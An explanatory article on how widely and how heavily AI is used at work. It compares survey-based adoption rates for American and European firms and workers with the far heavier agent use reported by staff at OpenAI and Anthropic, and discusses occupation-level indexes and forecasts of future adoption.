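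The Census Bureau's new question tested the prediction a few months later, and the result was 17 percent. This confirmed that the old wording had hidden a good deal of use, but the predicted 34 percent was twice the result. The error is even larger with newer data, because the prediction was based on figures from early 2025. By October, about 10 percent of American firms used AI in production, and the same method applied to that figure predicts 45.4 percent.

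The economists considered whether firm size explained the difference, since the European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees. Removing those firms from the American figures makes little difference. The economists think the European survey's list of technologies is a more likely cause, and note that the Census Bureau also finds higher rates when it asks more detailed questions. Even so, the 23 percent of firms that reported employees using AI is well below 34 percent.

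The old American question may also have counted uses of AI outside production. European firms that used AI only for marketing could report it in a separate category. American firms had only one question, so some may have answered "yes" because they used AI for marketing or office work. If so, the 7 percent already included other uses, and multiplying it by the European ratio counted some of them twice.

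The industry figures are consistent with this. The new wording multiplied the rate by about 1.5 in professional services, where almost any office task can count as producing a service, and by about 2.6 in manufacturing, where production is easier to distinguish from other work. But even 2.6 is only about half the European ratio, so the list of technologies, or something else about the two surveys, must account for much of the difference.

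## AI company staff compared with the average worker

Most of the surveys so far record whether people use AI, not how much. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at the prices the company charges its customers. In May 2026, 55 percent of American workers did not use generative AI for their jobs. Someone who works at an AI company can therefore know the national adoption rate and still be badly wrong about how much AI other people use.

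### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic use

The $2,400 figure comes from a report OpenAI published in November, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises. It is the dollar value of researchers' use of agents, programs that work through a task by themselves instead of answering one question at a time. Agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. The total exceeds 24 hours because researchers run several agents at once, and more than two-thirds of them averaged a daily peak of at least four.

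OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, so the $2,400 measures usage rather than spending. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in September, counts everyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who maintain its computers. The median was just over $600 a day in mid-August, so it roughly quadrupled in two months. That fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

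AI use varies widely even within OpenAI. In mid-August, a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 of AI a day, nearly 12 times the median. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers were using $23,000 a day by November.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed in its October 2026 stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. A Chinese news brief, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), adds that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If both figures count lines of code, engineers who still wrote as much by hand as they contributed in 2024 would account for about 2 percent of the new total, and Claude for about 98 percent. Either Claude's share is well above 90 percent, or "contributions" means something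 other than lines.

The share of code that AI writes is also different from the share of work it does. The Rundown AI also describes Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The estimate relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

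### How much everyone else uses

By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 40.7 percent in the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025. Past-week use was 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 35.2 percent in November 2025, according to the FRED Blog.

In the November figures, 86 percent of the people who used generative AI at work had used it in the past week. In Gallup's February 2026 survey, 44 percent of the people who had used AI at work during the year used it less than once a week, which suggests much lighter use. The difference probably comes from the wording of the questions, because someone who tried a chatbot twice in a year may not say they use one for their job.

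Data on hours are scarcer. Executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported using AI for 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. OpenAI's figure of 5.7 agent workdays a day comes to 228 hours over five days, about 150 times as much. The two figures measure different things, though, because the executives reported their own time and an agent can run for hours unattended.

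Claude Enterprise is Anthropic's version of Claude for large organisations. Its users who do not write code bring in under $75 a month on average, according to the company's IPO filing (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). The median OpenAI researcher uses about $50,000 worth of AI over 21 working days, nearly 700 times as much. This comparison is also rough, because it sets one company's list prices against another company's revenue. But even if list prices overstated the researcher's use tenfold, the gap would still be nearly 70-fold. And the office workers are AI users with a paid account at work, which most people don't have.

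### One word for two kinds of user

Surveys count an OpenAI researcher and an executive as one user each, however much each of them uses AI. A programmer who runs four agents all day and hears that 41 percent of workers use generative AI may assume that four in ten workers use it the way programmers do. Someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym once a week may assume that the 41 percent use it just as lightly, and so underestimate how much work AI does in total.

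An office of 100 people that matched the November 2025 survey would have 12 people who use AI daily, 23 who use it weekly but not daily, six who use it less often and 59 who don't use it. The hours in this table are invented and include time when agents run unattended.

| Workers | AI hours per person per week | Total hours | Share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 daily users who run agents | 40 | 80 | 52 percent |
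| 10 other daily users | 5 | 50 | 32 percent |
| 23 weekly users | 1 | 23 | 15 percent |
| 6 occasional users | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 percent |
| 59 non-users | 0 | 0 | 0 percent |

The office's 41 AI users average 3.8 hours a week, but the median is one hour. Two people account for 52 percent of the total. If they doubled their hours, total use would rise by 52 percent while the adoption rate stayed at 41 percent. An AI company's sales can therefore rise sharply in a year when very few people start using its products.

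OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) measures AI use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In June 2026, the company's coding agent, Codex, accounted for more than 85 percent of the tokens that models produced for the average OpenAI employee, and 99.8 percent for the company as a whole. The company-wide figure is higher because it counts employees in proportion to their use instead of equally, and the heaviest Codex users used far more AI than anyone else. Weighting firms by employment changes their adoption rate in the same way.

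### How economists measured the depth of use

In September 2026, the St. Louis Fed published two indexes that measure how far AI has spread within occupations and within tasks. Bick and colleagues built them from the answers of nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey between August 2025 and May 2026.

Respondents first typed in their job title, which the researchers matched to a standard list of occupations. A Labor Department database called O*NET lists about 2,000 work activities and rates how important each one is in each occupation. The survey used it to show each person the ten most important tasks in their occupation. People ticked the tasks they performed, 4.7 on average, and those who used generative AI at work then ticked the ones it regularly helped with. For an occupation $o$ and a task $t$, the indexes are

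$$A_o = \frac{\text{workers in } o \text{ who use AI for their job}}{\text{workers in } o} \qquad A_t = \frac{\text{workers who use AI for } t}{\text{workers who do } t}$$

| Adoption rate | Share of occupations | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20 percent | more than 80 percent | more than 40 percent |
| Above 50 percent | 40 percent | less than 3 percent |
| Above 70 percent | 16 percent | none |

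Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". The "less than 3 percent" is the share of tasks for which most of the people who do them use AI. Workers use AI for far more than 3 percent of their tasks. The researchers weighted occupations by the number of people in them, so "80 percent of occupations" means the occupations that employ 80 percent of workers.

An occupation can have a high AI adoption rate even if none of its tasks does. If each worker does five tasks and has an independent 30 percent chance of using AI for each one, about 83 percent of workers would use AI for at least one task (1 − 0.7⁵). In practice the chances are not independent, because some workers use AI for many tasks and others for none.

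The published distribution of task rates allows a rough estimate of how many tasks the average user regularly does with AI. If each band is counted at its midpoint, AI regularly helps with about 20 percent of all worker-task pairs. That is about one task per worker, or a little over two per user.

The indexes leave out tasks below an occupation's top ten and any AI that workers don't notice. They also record whether AI regularly helps with a task, but not for how long, so a lawyer who has a chatbot check one paragraph of each contract counts the same as one who has it draft every contract.

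Chat logs are limited as a source because a chatbot's developer usually doesn't know its users' occupations. Bick and colleagues note that more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Most people edit as part of something else, such as preparing a report.

### Differences between occupations

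| Occupation | Workers who use generative AI for their job |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 81.2 percent |
| Chief executives | 79.7 percent |
| Software developers | 78.8 percent |
| Special education teachers | 70.9 percent |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8 percent |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 13.8 percent |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6 percent |
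| Animal caretakers | 5.3 percent |

Some of these figures may be very imprecise, because an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be ranked. With 20 respondents, the margin of error on a rate near 50 percent is about 22 points. The highest and lowest rates in such a ranking also tend to be partly due to chance.

About a fifth of software developers said they did not use generative AI for their jobs. That share is probably smaller now, because the figure averages over a period when use was rising. But it suggests that Anthropic's engineers are unusual even among professional programmers. AI use is lower for individual programming tasks. Of the people who design integrated computer systems, 59.5 percent use AI for that task, as do 54.6 percent of those who design websites or web applications.

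About 80 percent of chief executives use generative AI, roughly the same share as software developers. If the executives' hours of use resemble those in the four-country survey, most of them use it lightly, and the two groups spend very different amounts of time with it despite their similar adoption rates.

AI adoption differs across industries in a similar way. In Census Bureau data from late 2025, the adoption rate among professional services firms was nearly three times the rate among manufacturers.

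People who know what AI can do can still misjudge who uses it. Researchers have scored how "exposed" each occupation is to AI, and Bick and colleagues tested how well several of these scores predict adoption. The best explained 53 percent of the variation in adoption between occupations, and the worst 5 percent. Medical secretaries work mostly with text and records, and their predicted adoption rate was 61 percent, but the measured rate was less than 17 percent. Bick and colleagues point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. The predictions can also be too low. Special education teachers used AI at about twice the predicted rate.

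### What employers' encouragement does

Some of the variation in chatbot use comes from employers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, uses surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024, in 11 occupations that seemed well suited to chatbots. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbots, 83 percent used them, compared with 47 percent of other workers. Encouragement probably doesn't explain the whole 36-point gap, since employers have more reason to encourage chatbots where they are useful.

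Chatbot adoption was high in Denmark, but use was not heavy, and users saved only about 3 percent of their working time on average. The result is of historical interest because the chatbots of 2024 were much weaker than today's, but it shows that an employer can get most of its staff to use chatbots without changing much of their working day.

American employers describe something similar. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* reports a May 2026 survey of businesses in the bank's part of the Midwest and South. Thirty-four percent said a small share of their employees used AI regularly, according to TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* Another 36 percent gave answers that included employees only testing it.

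OpenAI's researchers are encouraged to use AI in ways that few other workers are. They don't pay for the models, they can ask the people who built them for help, and their employer wants them to show what the product can do.

### Whether insiders see the future early

People in AI companies reply that they may be unrepresentative today, but so were the first people to have email, and that others will do in a few years what they do now. OpenAI says its staff's habits reflect "what we believe will be the future of work". The company profits if businesses believe this, but it also gives evidence.

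The best evidence concerns employees who are not engineers. The average engineer at OpenAI had moved most of their AI use from ChatGPT to Codex by December 2025. The legal, finance and recruiting departments followed around April 2026, and switched much faster. By June, median use in the legal department was 13 times its November level. Outside the company, the number of individual users who are not developers had grown 137-fold since August 2025, but from a low base. With the same growth, a product that started with 1,000 such users would have 137,000, still a tiny fraction of the workforce.

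In national surveys, the share of American workers who use generative AI for their jobs also rose, from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026. The share of work hours in which people use it has risen too, according to the FRED Blog. Workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. Bick and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn to use AI in one part of their work and then extend it to others. If so, today's light users will become heavier ones. But the keenest people may have started first, in which case later adopters won't necessarily come to use it as heavily.

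One reason for doubt is that programming suits AI unusually well. Code is text, and a programmer can often test it by running it, whereas a nurse or a salesperson has no equivalent test. Codex has spread to OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters, but more than a quarter of the work that staff in business roles did with it was engineering or coding. No truck driver in the survey used AI for driving, and nobody who collected specimens from patients used it for that. Even at OpenAI, success at one kind of work is a poor guide to success at another. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs that researchers gave them, but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

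Cost is another obstacle. At list prices, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, more than almost any employer would pay to equip one worker. Prices are falling, and Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with the previous version, according to Anthropic's filing. Bringing $2,400 down to about $24 would take nine cuts of that size. Other workers could also get most of the benefit from far less use.

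People who use AI occasionally may also continue to use it only occasionally. Bick and colleagues found that, among people who use generative AI for work, average weekly hours of use have been flat since November 2024. The rise in AI-assisted work hours could therefore come almost entirely from new users. This is the strongest evidence against the insiders' view, but a flat average can hide growth among existing users because new users pull the average down. Suppose 31 of 100 workers used AI for five hours a week in 2024, and 14 more had joined by 2026 at two hours a week each. For the average to stay at five, the original 31 must have increased their use to about 6.4 hours. Data that followed the same people over time would show whether this happened.

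The surveys are better evidence that more workers will use AI than that they will use it the way OpenAI's researchers do. AI use at work has grown by about seven percentage points a year since August 2024. At that rate, it would take until about 2031 to reach the 79 percent that software developers already report. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent gives nearly the same date. If the ceiling is below 79 percent, the average worker will never catch up with today's developers, who are themselves far behind the staff of AI companies.
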